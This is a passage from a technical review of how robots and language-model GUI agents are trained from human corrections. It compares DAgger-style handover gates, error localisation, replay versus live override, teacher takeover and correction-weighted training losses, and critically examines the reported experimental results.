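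SafeDAgger switches often because it uses the same prediction to start and end help, so control can pass back and forth when the prediction hovers around the threshold. LazyDAgger starts help when the network predicts that the robot's action will differ from the teacher's by more than $\beta_H$. During a takeover the teacher's actions are known, so LazyDAgger measures the actual difference and ends help when it falls below a stricter threshold, $\beta_R < \beta_H$. The gap between the thresholds reduces switching, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the teacher's actions so that each takeover covers a wider range of states.

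Hoque and colleagues compared LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger on three simulated walking and running bodies, with a trained program as the teacher. LazyDAgger reduced context switches by 79%, 56% and 46%, an average of about 60%. On two of the bodies, its takeovers were longer, so it lowered the total burden only if a switch took longer than 4.3 or 7.6 actions. The methods also differed in when takeovers started, as well as when they ended. They set SafeDAgger's threshold so that about 20% of the initial data counted as unsafe, but tuned LazyDAgger's starting threshold upwards from that point. Some of the reduction may therefore come from starting takeovers less readily.

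In a later test, a real robot had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth with help from a human teacher. Each method had ten trials, and the robot did not learn from the help it received. It completed the task twice with SafeDAgger's gate and eight times with LazyDAgger's. The number of switches fell from 53 to 21, while human actions rose from 34 to 43. The thresholds $\beta_R$ and $\beta_H$ were equal, so a gap between them can't explain the improvement. The more likely cause is that LazyDAgger ended help based on the actual difference between the robot's and the human's actions. Both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the gate never switched control to the human when the robot needed help, and changing the rule for ending help would not fix that.

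### Working to a budget

LazyDAgger's thresholds need tuning by trial and error, and each trial uses more of the teacher's time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, instead let the user choose a budget, $\alpha_h$, the desired share of steps at which the robot requests a takeover. They also replaced the predicted difference with two other measures:

$$g(s) = \mathbb{1}[\,\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta_h \ \text{ or } \ 1 - \hat{Q}(s, \pi(s)) > \beta_h\,]$$

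Novelty is the disagreement within an ensemble, as in EnsembleDAgger. Risk is $1 - \hat{Q}$, where $\hat{Q}$ estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state. Risk covers familiar but difficult moments, such as lowering a ring onto a peg. To learn $\hat{Q}$, the software assigns 1 to successful end states and trains the estimate for every other state to be almost equal to the estimate for the next one. Success at the end of a run gradually raises the estimates for the states that led to it. This requires a reliable signal of success, which software agents often lack. Control returns to the robot when the risk is below its median and the robot's action is close enough to the teacher's.

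With a budget of 1%, the software sets each starting threshold at the 99th percentile of the values in states the robot has already visited. Novelty and risk each get their own 1%, so the total can exceed the budget. Hoque and colleagues measured 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, or up to 1.9% together. A budget also doesn't limit missed failures. If the agent errs in 10% of its steps and the gate flags 2%, it will miss most of the errors, however well it ranks them.

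The main test was a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and places it over a peg. All the interactive methods started from 30 human demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps. Without help, the ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger, and 24 each for SafeDAgger and behaviour cloning. Removing either novelty or risk reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49.

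ThriftyDAgger also collected far more data than HG-DAgger, with about 4,150 teacher actions after the initial demonstrations compared with about 1,700. Its higher success rate may therefore come as much from the number of labels as from how they were selected. In a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions but succeeded slightly less often, in 52 of 100 attempts compared with 56 for HG-DAgger. Its advantage was fewer interruptions, with 84 takeovers in the ring task compared with 124 for HG-DAgger.

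A user study measured the effect on people by having ten participants each supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the automatic gates, participants played a memory card game until a robot asked for help. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots, so they could not play. The table gives averages per session.

| Method | Takeovers | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found | Seconds controlling robots |
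|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game | 533 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 |

The last column understates the work under HG-DAgger, because participants had to pay attention for the whole session, 793 seconds on average. They rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods, and felt that they had to keep helping SafeDAgger in very similar states.

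### Gates on language-model agents

All of these experiments used robots or simulators and date from before 2025. Newer robotics work continues the approach, though in *WISER-RL* (2026) a GPT model, rather than a person, takes over when the robot's sampled actions disagree too much. Recent tests on language-model agents suggest that the agent's own confidence is a weak basis for a gate.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, tested whether output confidence could separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones for agents that operate phones, computers and browsers. They used AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random unfamiliar input as more doubtful than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. Confidence scored 67% on phones and about 57% on computers and browsers. A confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs also accepted 85% to 94% of unfamiliar ones.

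Their alternative checks the agent's input instead of its output. It converts each screenshot and instruction into a vector, measures the vector's distance $d$ from the average of the training data, and fits several bell curves to the training distances. The gate flags an input if $d$ lies outside every interval $[\mu_j - n\sigma_j,\ \mu_j + n\sigma_j]$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the centre and width of curve $j$, and $n$ sets how strict the gate is. It was at least 89% accurate on all eight test datasets and 100% accurate on five.

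That is less impressive for error-driven collection than it sounds, because "unfamiliar" here meant coming from a different dataset, and an agent can fail in a familiar app and succeed in an unfamiliar one. The method's accuracy also depended on the underlying model, falling to 33% on phones with OS-Atlas. When a larger cloud model took over flagged steps, the step success rate improved by 9.4%.

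Another option is to train the agent to rate its own actions. In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score each action of a phone agent from 1 to 5 and replace any that scored below 5. They then trained the agent to produce a score with every action and to ask for help when the score fell below a chosen threshold. The resulting agent completed 88.2% of a set of difficult tasks, compared with 14.3% for the original. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for help, because the new agent had also been trained on similar tasks. Training the agent this way did not in itself save labels, because GPT-4o, the teacher, proposed an action at every step.

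Many developers can't read a model's internal probabilities. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) notes that the most capable coding agents run on closed models, that they are often confidently wrong, and that sampling many answers at every step takes too much compute. It instead uses a small second model to calculate the probability of the text the agent has already written. This gives an outside measure of doubt, although the small model may also assign a high probability to a familiar-looking mistake.

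An agent's confidence also has to be about the right question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose confidence that they should use a tool and confidence in their final answer are wrong in opposite directions, so no single adjustment corrects both. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent separately rates from 0 to 1 how much the user has left unspecified. If an agent doesn't know which shoe size to order, it needs an answer from the user, because an annotator's demonstration would only teach it to guess.

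*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) evaluates 14 measures of uncertainty by re-running agents with and without intervention, and concludes that accurate failure prediction does not by itself make intervention effective. The agent may already have sent an order, for example, or the website may be down. A correction that comes too late to save a run can still teach the agent what to do next time. A gate that is bad at preventing failures could therefore still be good at choosing demonstrations for training, and the reverse is also possible.

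## Finding the faulty step and recording a correction

After a gate flags a failed run, someone has to work out which action to correct. Suppose a shopping agent must put the cheapest running shoes in size 42 into the basket. Twenty steps later, it reports success with an expensive pair in the basket. The failure is visible on the last screen, but the mistake happened earlier. The agent opened the first result, chose the right size and tapped the basket button, which would have been correct if the cheapest pair had been listed first.

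The agent made its first mistake at step 8, when it opened the sorting menu, tapped "Most popular" and then treated the shoes as sorted by price. The later steps would have made sense if the shoes had been sorted that way. An annotator who corrected only step 20 could teach the agent not to report success with these shoes in the basket, but the agent would still misuse the sorting menu in the next run.

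The first key error is step 8, where the run went off course. It need not be the agent's first mistake. Suppose the agent had tapped the camera icon by mistake at step 3 and gone back at step 4. That tap wouldn't explain the failure, because the agent would have recovered from it by step 5.

### Tracing a failure back to its source

In one real run annotated for *CUADebug*, an agent had to add up monthly sales in a spreadsheet and draw a line chart, but its finished chart had points with no lines between them. The annotators traced the error to step 21, where the agent assumed it had selected "Points and Lines" although "Points Only" was highlighted on the screen. Their correction was to select the right chart type before continuing.

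They could see the task, a screenshot of every step with the agent's clicks marked, the agent's stated reasoning and sometimes a video. To trace a failure back, they asked whether each step introduced a new error or inherited an earlier one. Their evidence had to be concrete, such as a mismatch between what the agent said it was doing and what the next screenshot showed.

Two researchers separately labelled the faulty step in each of the 204 failed runs. They chose the same step in 175 runs (85.8%) and settled the other 29 by discussion. They agreed on the general type of error, such as misreading the screen or following a wrong plan, in 94.6% of runs.

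The researchers could also see a model's proposed diagnosis, which may have led them both to the same answer. That probably explains only part of their agreement. The paper's automatic debugger, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same step as the final human label in about 68 of the 204 runs. If the proposals they saw were about that accurate, the researchers agreed on at least 107 of the other 136 runs, or 79%, without following the model.

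Some failures have no obvious first key error. In 21 runs, the main problem was an inefficient strategy, such as repeating actions of little value, and any one of those actions might have been harmless on its own. In another 20, the task was impossible and the agent should have reported that. One annotator might place this error at the first step, and another at the point where the screen showed that the task was impossible. Omissions are also hard to place, because an agent that fails to rename a file does nothing visibly wrong until it clicks "Save".

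In other failures, the agent isn't at fault. *CUADebug*'s annotators attributed 13 runs to outside causes, including ten in which the task or its automatic check was ambiguous or wrong. Correcting the agent in such a run could replace a good action with a bad one. The phone maker vivo therefore checks for other causes first, according to its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026). Its software looks for popups, network faults, missing permissions and app crashes, then for a badly written task or a faulty check, and attributes the failure to the agent only if it finds none of these. The order matters because a lost connection and an agent that has lost track of its task can leave almost identical records.

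On this evidence, automatic debuggers can't yet replace the annotators. On the 144 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best debugger found the exact faulty step in 29.2% and came within two steps in 47.9%. Newer models now outperform the ones these debuggers used, so the gap may be smaller today.

### Correcting a recorded run

The simplest way to collect a correction is to replay the run after it has failed, as Xiaomi's annotators do. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, the failed runs come from automated tests, limited releases and users' phones, and the team first removes personal details such as names and order numbers.

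Each training example contains the instruction, the screenshot at the faulty step, the actions that led there, the agent's original action, and the annotator's correction, error type and reason. During training, the earlier steps serve as history and the annotator's action is the label. For the shopping run, the screenshot would show the open sorting menu, and the label would be "tap Price: low to high".

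UI-TARS, a ByteDance agent from January 2025, is an earlier case of the same approach. Its annotators also corrected errors in runs recorded beforehand.

Xiaomi's team argues that most later errors follow from the first key error, so its annotators correct only that one. This saves a lot of work. In the shopping run, the annotator would correct one step instead of judging the remaining twelve, most of which were reasonable responses to the wrong list.

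But correcting the first error doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete the rest of the task. *CUADebug* tested this by restarting Claude 4.5 Sonnet one step before the annotated error in each of its 144 failed runs. The agent completed 20 tasks when it received only a record of its earlier actions. When it also received the human diagnosis and correction, it completed 46, but most runs still failed.

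In 75 of the runs with human guidance, the agent avoided its original error. By the paper's definitions, it then made a new critical error in 46 of them and none in 29. These two numbers may be swapped, because 46 is also the number of tasks the agent completed, and the same match appears in almost all the other rows of the results. Either way, at least 29 of the 75 runs contained another critical error. An annotator who labels only the first error would have to wait for the agent to fail again before correcting the next.

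The comparison probably overstates the value of the human diagnosis, because only the runs with a diagnosis also gave the agent descriptions of the screen from helper programs after each action. The researchers describe the experiment as a comparison of whole packages. It also tested whether putting a correction in the agent's instructions helped, not whether training on that correction would.

A machine diagnosis worked almost as well, with 41 completed tasks, even though it usually named a different step than the annotators did. The agent could still use a roughly correct explanation of what had gone wrong. Such errors may matter more in training data, because each label applies to one particular screen. If an annotator marks step 9 of the shopping run instead of step 8, the training example will teach the agent what to do with a wrongly sorted list, but not how to sort it correctly.

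### Correcting the agent as it works

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes ByteDance's switch to live override for its next generation of agents. A person supervises the agent and can replace any action before the computer performs it. The report argues that replay reveals weaknesses only after the agent has failed, when it is too late to intervene.

The annotator works on a task in a virtual computer or browser, with live video of the screen. At each step, the current agent suggests possible actions and gives its reasoning. The annotator either accepts a suggestion or enters a better action with a new explanation. The computer performs the chosen action, and the agent makes its next suggestions from the resulting screen. The team regularly updates the agent and the tasks so that annotators keep working on the agent's current weaknesses.

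Live override produces a complete run in which a person has approved or supplied every action. In the shopping example, the annotator would accept the first seven actions, replace the tap on "Most popular" and then continue with a correctly sorted list. A later mistake, such as choosing the wrong size, would appear in the same session. With replay, the team might find that mistake only after correcting the first one, retraining the agent and letting it try again.

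Live override also lets the annotator prevent harm, for example by stopping an email to the wrong person before the agent sends it. A correction made during replay comes after the email has been sent, so it can only teach the agent not to repeat the mistake.

The drawback of live override is that it needs a person at every step. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of 20 steps and fails in 30 of them. Under live override, annotators must judge all 2,000 actions. If a gate correctly identifies the 30 failures, replay requires them to inspect at most 600 actions, and fewer if they can quickly find the error. But the gate might miss some failures, and replay would give the team 30 corrections instead of 100 checked runs. ByteDance's claim that live override is more efficient therefore depends on how the team measures efficiency. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* gives no annotation times that would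 settle the question.

Annotators reviewing a replay also have hindsight. Someone who has seen the chart without lines knows to look for a mistake in the chart settings. A live annotator has to notice the wrong chart type before the agent moves on, when nothing looks wrong yet. Accepting an action is usually quicker than replacing it, so an annotator may be tempted to approve a doubtful one.

Data from live override is only partly "on-policy", meaning that it comes from the states the current agent visits, though ByteDance's team describes it as strictly so. The agent suggests the actions, and where several routes would work, the run often follows the one the agent prefers, which a demonstration from scratch might not. But when the annotator replaces a wrong action, the computer never performs it, so the agent never reaches the state it would have led to. Like a correction of the first key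 error, live override therefore teaches the agent to avoid the photo page but not how to leave it.

An annotator would sometimes have to deliberately let the agent take a wrong action to collect examples of recovery, which DAgger collects routinely.

vivo also uses live checking for its highest-quality data. The agent suggests an action on a real phone, and the annotator confirms it with one click or adjusts it. If the suggested tap is a few dozen pixels off, for example, the annotator can drag it to the right place. vivo lets other agents run without supervision to collect more data, and sends their failures for correction afterwards. This reserves human attention for some of the runs, but the unsupervised ones then depend on an automatic check to find their errors.

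The timing of a correction may also affect the quality of its explanation. In a separate project to collect demonstrations, ByteDance's team first asked people to add their reasoning after they had finished. People could rarely reconstruct what they had been thinking, so the team asked them to speak their thoughts aloud as they worked. Xiaomi's annotators, who write their reasons after an agent fails, may not have this problem because they explain the agent's error from the evidence on the screen and don't have to remember their own thoughts.

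### Letting a teacher take over

To produce examples of recovery, Xiaomi's team also has another model, the teacher, take over from the agent, so this part of the process can run without a person.

At every step, the teacher receives the screenshot, the history, the goal and the agent's action, and gives a score with a reason. If the score stays below a threshold for several steps in a row, the teacher takes over, performs a limited number of actions to correct the run, and returns control to the agent.

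If the shopping agent opened the photo page, granted camera access and took a picture, the teacher might give all three actions a low score. The teacher could then go back to the shop's home page and tap the search bar, which would give the agent an example of how to leave the photo page. The agent would continue from there. The data includes the agent's mistakes, the teacher's scores and reasons, the correction and the steps that followed it, with a flag showing whether the agent or the teacher performed each action.

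Takeover depends on the teacher detecting the mistake. If the teacher also treated "Most popular" as sorting the shoes by price, it would give the later steps good scores and never take over. Waiting for several low scores avoids interruptions over a single harmless mistake, but one disastrous action, such as deleting a file, doesn't trigger a takeover by itself.

An error can also do more damage the longer it goes uncorrected. Bu and colleagues measured this with the 1,216 test cases of GUI-RobustEval, the benchmark of replayed failures on which OpenCUA-32B did worse the later it took over. For six other agents, the table shows the percentage of tasks each completed after taking over one, three or five steps past the key error, and how often it recognised the error immediately.

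| Agent | One step after the error | Three steps | Five steps | Recognised the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| RoTS-32B | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 58.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT 5.1 | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

Every agent completed fewer tasks when it took over after five steps than after one. OpenCUA-7B lost more than a third of its successes, while RoTS-32B, which Bu and colleagues trained on examples of recovery, lost about a fifth. They suggest that the computer drifts further from the state the task requires, and that the wrong steps in the history mislead the agent. A small part of the decline may also come from the 50-step limit, because the replayed steps counted towards it and agents that took over later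 had fewer left.

OpenCUA-7B noticed errors more often than UI-TARS-1.5-7B but completed fewer tasks. After noticing an error, an agent still has to recover from it and finish the task.

Some errors were also much harder to undo than others. The average success rate was 43.1% when the original error was choosing the wrong button or menu item, but only 12.7% when the agent had been working on the wrong file, cells or slide. Choosing the wrong button often produces an obviously wrong screen, while work on the wrong file can look normal, so a teacher that watches for repeated or failed actions may step in most often where the agent already has the best chance of recovering.

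These results give developers a reason to test a shorter waiting period before Xiaomi's teacher takes over, even if it causes more unnecessary takeovers. They don't directly measure the harm from a late takeover, because the teacher has already judged the recent steps to be poor, whereas the agents in GUI-RobustEval received no warning.

### When the state cannot be restored

Bu and colleagues could test recovery because they used virtual computers. They started from a saved copy of the system and repeated the recorded actions to reach the moment they wanted. To make this reliable, they turned off automatic updates and notifications, and people checked that the replayed states matched the originals. Replay allows rollback, or restoring the environment to its state just before an error. An annotator can then try a correction and see whether it works. The method Speculative Rollback Correction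 is named after this operation.

Repeating the same actions on a real phone doesn't necessarily lead back to the same screen, because the prices may have changed, the login may have expired, or the agent may already have placed the order. vivo's team runs its agents on hundreds of phones with live accounts and accepts that it can't restore the phones to their earlier states.

When an agent makes an isolated mistake at step $N$, the team keeps the first $N-1$ steps and repairs only that action. A stronger teacher model receives the screenshot, goal and history and suggests the right action. If the teacher isn't confident, or if the case involves something difficult such as a complex account state, a person makes the correction instead. The data that remains is

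$$(x,\ h_N,\ a_N^{*})$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $h_N$ contains the correct steps so far and the screen at step $N$, and $a_N^{*}$ is the repaired action. Nothing after step $N$ remains, because those steps followed from the error.

Nobody can test the repaired action in the original run. In the shopping example, the teacher might suggest tapping "Price: low to high" without knowing that the app first requires the user to choose a category. The correction would look right in the screenshot but fail on the phone. vivo reduces this risk by repairing a step only if the right action doesn't depend on how the phone would respond. This makes the corrections more reliable, but it excludes errors that take some exploration to fix.

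If the first $N-1$ steps are correct, the agent hasn't yet gone off course at step $N$, so the repaired action teaches it to avoid the error. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* instead says that these labels teach the agent how to act after it has gone off course, which doesn't match the procedure it describes. The report acknowledges that this offline process can't produce complete recovery runs and that the team has to collect them in a later round on real phones.

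Sometimes vivo's team changes the task instead of the action. Suppose an agent compares headphones in two shops but can't buy the cheaper pair because the account has no payment method. A teacher model cuts the failed purchase from the recording and rewrites the instruction to cover only the comparison. The recording now shows a successful run of an easier task, and nobody has to operate the phone again. But it doesn't show what the agent should do when it can't pay.

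Xiaomi's takeover needs no rollback because the teacher acts during the run. The phone performs the teacher's actions, so the recording shows what those actions did. Live override has the same advantage. Both methods require a teacher to be available during the run, whereas an annotator can repair a recorded step days later.

### Do the corrections improve the agent?

The three technical reports don't answer this question because none of them includes an ablation of its corrections, an experiment that would remove or replace the corrections to measure their effect.

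Xiaomi's finished agent completed 72.0% of the tasks in the team's own benchmark on real phones, compared with 33% for the best open-source agent the team tested. But Xiaomi's agent had also learned from ordinary demonstrations, runs by a stronger agent and two stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. Any of these could explain much of the difference. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* analyses that agent's reinforcement learning in detail, but doesn't compare live override with replay or with ordinary demonstrations.

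vivo's team ran five sets of ablations on other parts of its system. In the most relevant one, it started from an agent that completed 74.9% of tasks and continued training it with reinforcement learning. Using stored runs left the agent at 73.9%, while letting it act on live phones raised the figure to 82.0%. Seeing the results of its own actions evidently helped the agent. This doesn't mean that corrections to stored runs are useless, because the stored runs in this experiment provided scores for past actions, whereas a correction supplies a better action.

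*CUADebug* comes closer to testing human corrections, but its experiment gave them to an agent as instructions and trained nothing.

Bu and colleagues isolated the effect of recovery examples on training, though models produced those examples. They compared recoveries from human and agent errors, and also varied the share of recovery steps in a training set of 100,000 steps. Among the shares tested, 10% worked best, and the agent completed 21.4% of OSWorld tasks. At 30%, it completed only 14.8%, fewer than an agent trained without recovery steps. They attribute this to ineffective reflection, and found that even their final agents sometimes wasted steps by doubting themselves too much.

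A similar experiment with human corrections would keep the starting model and the number of training steps the same, and replace some of the ordinary demonstrations with corrections. It would also need to test corrections of the first key error separately from recoveries. A correction of the first key error shows a good action on a normal screen, so a large share of these corrections in the training data might not make an agent too quick to treat its own actions as mistakes, the way too many recoveries did.

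## Training on corrections and on the steps nobody corrected

Suppose an annotator supervises the shopping agent through a ten-step run by live override. At step 6, the agent proposes tapping "Most popular" in the sorting menu, and the annotator replaces this with "Price: low to high". The annotator accepts the other nine proposed actions. The developer must then decide which of the ten steps to train on.

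### Three training sets from one run

The smallest possible training set has one example. The input is the instruction and the history up to the open sorting menu, and the label is the annotator's action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a_6^{*} \mid h_6, x)$$

The history $h_6$ includes the first five steps, but the loss doesn't score them. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* uses its annotators' corrections this way. Its labels also contain written reasoning, so the loss sums one such term for every word fragment in the response.

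The developer can instead treat the nine accepted actions as labels too, which gives ten examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} - w \sum_{t \neq 6} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, x)$$

The weight $w$ sets how much an accepted step counts compared with the correction. At $w = 1$, training is behaviour cloning on the whole run.

If the agent gave the annotator's action a probability of 0.05 and each accepted action 0.9, the correction adds 3.0 to the loss and the nine accepted steps add about 0.1 each. The accepted steps have little effect at first because the agent already gives those actions a high probability. They matter if training on the correction starts to change the agent's behaviour on other steps. If the probability of an accepted action fell to 0.3, its contribution to the loss would rise to 1.2, and training would push the probability back up.

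Neither training set shows how to recover from the wrong tap. If the annotator had let it go through and then reopened the menu at step 7, the loss would score that action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a_7^{*} \mid h_7, x)$$

Here $h_7$ contains the wrong tap and the wrongly sorted list. The loss has no separate term for the tap, because using it as a label would make the agent more likely to repeat it. The developer can still add terms for the accepted steps.

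### Keeping the skills the agent already has

Training on corrections alone can make an agent worse at steps it already got right, because the model uses the same parameters on every screen. After training on several hundred corrections in which a person chose "Price: low to high", the agent might tap that option even when the user asked for the newest shoes. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

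Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, point out that an agent retrained without its own accepted steps may behave quite differently from before. Because each action affects which states come next, the agent then reaches other states and makes new mistakes that the corrections don't cover. Training on the accepted steps keeps the agent close to its previous behaviour, so it continues to reach the states where people corrected it.

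Teams usually protect against forgetting by mixing in other data. Xiaomi's team trains on its corrections together with demonstrations of common tasks, a much broader set of automatically collected runs, and examples of planning, reflection and memory. ByteDance's team adds general chat and reasoning data, according to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*. Wang and colleagues used about 30% general data when adapting an existing model to computer use on a limited budget. In a separate test, their agent did slightly worse at computer tasks when they removed the general text from the training mix. This suggests that unrelated text does no harm, but the test doesn't measure how much forgetting the mixture prevents, because its agent data were ordinary demonstrations.

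Mixing creates the opposite problem if corrections are rare. A developer who adds 1,000 corrections to 420,000 demonstrated steps and samples them all equally will train on a correction about once in every 420 examples. The developer can give the corrections more weight to keep them from having too little effect.

### Weighting the corrections

Mandlekar and colleagues call their version intervention-weighted regression. They put the human's actions in one dataset, $\mathcal{D}_I$, and the robot's own actions in another, $\mathcal{D}_R$, and draw equal numbers of examples from each. Their robot's actions are lists of numbers, so they minimise squared errors. With probabilities instead, the loss would be

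$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWR}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_I} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, x) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_R} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, x)$$

In the shopping run, the one corrected step would count as much as the nine accepted ones together. It gets this weight because people tend to take over at bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of actions works, so a takeover shows where the difficult part is and how to get through it.

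They tested the method on two tasks for a simulated robot arm: threading a rod through a ring, and putting a pod into a coffee machine and closing the lid. Operators watched the robot through a web browser and took over by moving a smartphone. One operator collected the threading data, and three collected the coffee machine data. Everyone started with 30 demonstrations, and each method then received about the same number of additional human actions. The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded.

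| Data added to the first 30 demonstrations | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Human takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers and the robot's own steps, unweighted | 74.7% | not reported |
| Takeovers and the robot's own steps, weighted | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On threading, takeovers were no better than ordinary demonstrations until the researchers both kept the robot's steps and weighted the human ones.

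Each method collected its own data, so some of the difference could come from better data. To check this, Mandlekar and colleagues trained every method on every other method's dataset. On HG-DAgger's threading data, HG-DAgger reached 75.3%, the unweighted method 80.0% and the weighted method 87.3%. The 12-point gap between HG-DAgger and the weighted method therefore came from the training recipe alone. On the weighted method's data, the unweighted method reached 86.0%, almost the same as the weighted one, so how much the weighting helps evidently depends on the data.

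All these figures come from the best checkpoint (saved version) of each training run, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use. Results on the coffee task also varied by about ten points.

Intervention-weighted regression trains on the robot's mistakes when a person intervenes late, because its $\mathcal{D}_R$ contains everything the robot did before the takeover, including the actions that made the takeover necessary. If an annotator watched the shopping agent tap "Most popular" and intervened one step later, the method would treat that tap as a positive example.

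### Silence as "good enough"

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) developed Expert Intervention Learning, which treats those last actions as mistakes. The method assumes that a supervisor who doesn't intervene considers the agent's action good enough, though not necessarily the one the supervisor would have chosen.

Their agent learns a cost $K_\theta(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and always picks the action with the lowest cost. A threshold $B$ separates good enough actions from bad ones. Each kind of step has its own penalty:

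- For a step that drew no intervention, the penalty is $\max(0,\ K_\theta(s,a) - B)$. It is zero once the cost is at or below the threshold.
- For the agent's last steps before a takeover, the penalty is $\max(0,\ B - K_\theta(s,a))$, which pushes the cost up to the threshold.
- For an action $a^{*}$ supplied by the person, the penalty is $\sum_{a'} \max(0,\ K_\theta(s,a^{*}) - K_\theta(s,a'))$. It is zero once no other action $a'$ has a lower cost.

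The total loss is the sum of these penalties, with a weight $\lambda$ on those for the person's actions. In the shopping run, the nine accepted actions would need a cost of at most $B$, "Most popular" would need a cost of at least $B$, and "Price: low to high" would need the lowest cost in the menu.

Expert Intervention Learning treats accepted steps differently from behaviour cloning. Suppose the agent closes a popup with the back button and the annotator accepts it, although tapping the "X" would have worked equally well. Behaviour cloning raises the probability of pressing the back button, which lowers the probability of every other action, including tapping the "X". Under Expert Intervention Learning, both actions can stay below the threshold.

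The developer must decide how many steps before a takeover to count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 for their small self-driving car because it planned 15 steps ahead. With live override, the developer doesn't have to guess this number, because the annotator rejects one particular action. The annotator also approves actions by clicking "accept" rather than by not intervening.

On the real car, a human supervisor trained each learner to take a sharp right turn without a collision. Behaviour cloning had not learned the turn after 1,680 human actions. HG-DAgger needed 223 human actions and Expert Intervention Learning needed 311, so learning from the steps the supervisor did not correct did not save labels here. It did produce smoother driving: the final Expert Intervention Learning controller scored 0.0135 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114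 for the human. But in simulation, with a program as the supervisor, Expert Intervention Learning needed the fewest expert actions.

Spencer and colleagues attribute the jerkiness to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. They also proved that an agent can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at staying out of trouble, because the loss for copying recoveries doesn't reward it for avoiding the need for help. The shopping agent, for example, could choose the wrong sorting option every time and then expertly reopen the menu. Correcting the first key error carries less of this risk because it labels the step at which the agent could still have avoided the problem.

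Because the supervisor was simulated, the researchers could also vary how readily it intervened. An intermediate setting worked best, because intervening too early kept the learner from making informative mistakes and intervening too late gave it little to learn from.

All of this depends on the supervisor applying a consistent standard. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) tested an inconsistent supervisor in *Expert Intervention Learning*, a longer version of the study. The supervisor was a trained network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking moments in a racing game. With this supervisor, Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first but then stopped improving.

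Real people also correct inconsistently. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote robot control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled, so a lack of intervention may mean only that the robot was still making progress. Their own actions were better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The paper therefore recommends using corrections as soft guidance. Software annotators may do better, because fine motor control is harder to correct than a menu choice. But giving corrections a large weight still magnifies any wrong ones.

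Another option is to infer what a lack of intervention means from the supervisor's behaviour. *MILE* (2025) does this by fitting a model of when a person will intervene. In a study with a real robot, where people intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, this model predicted interventions better than a standard neural classifier or a rule that always predicted no intervention.

### Mistakes as context

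Wang and colleagues used their demonstrators' mistakes to help train OpenCUA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the screenshots before and after each recorded action and checks whether the action was correct and necessary. If it wasn't, the model explains why, and the step does not become a training label. The software uses this explanation when it writes the reasoning for later steps. The agent can then learn from an example in which someone notices and repairs an earlier mistake, without learning to make the mistake.

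Training with this more detailed reasoning instead of a simpler style raised the success rate on OSWorld from 11.5% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that better self-correction explains the gain. But the detailed reasoning also included more planning and memory, so the experiment doesn't show how much the mistakes contributed.

Xiaomi's team treats repeated actions in automatically collected runs similarly. If an agent taps a frozen button four times and then goes back, the repeated taps stay in the history but are not used as labels. Going back is still a label, so the agent learns how to respond to a frozen button. Both teams keep the error as context but train only on sound actions. The share of such examples still matters, because Bu and colleagues found that too many recovery steps made their agent worse.

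### Data shaped by one model's weaknesses

Error-driven collection changes how often each situation appears in the training data. If $p(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs in ordinary use and $e(s)$ is the current agent's error rate there, the share of corrections that come from $s$ is

$$q(s) = \frac{p(s)\,e(s)}{\sum_{s'} p(s')\,e(s')}$$

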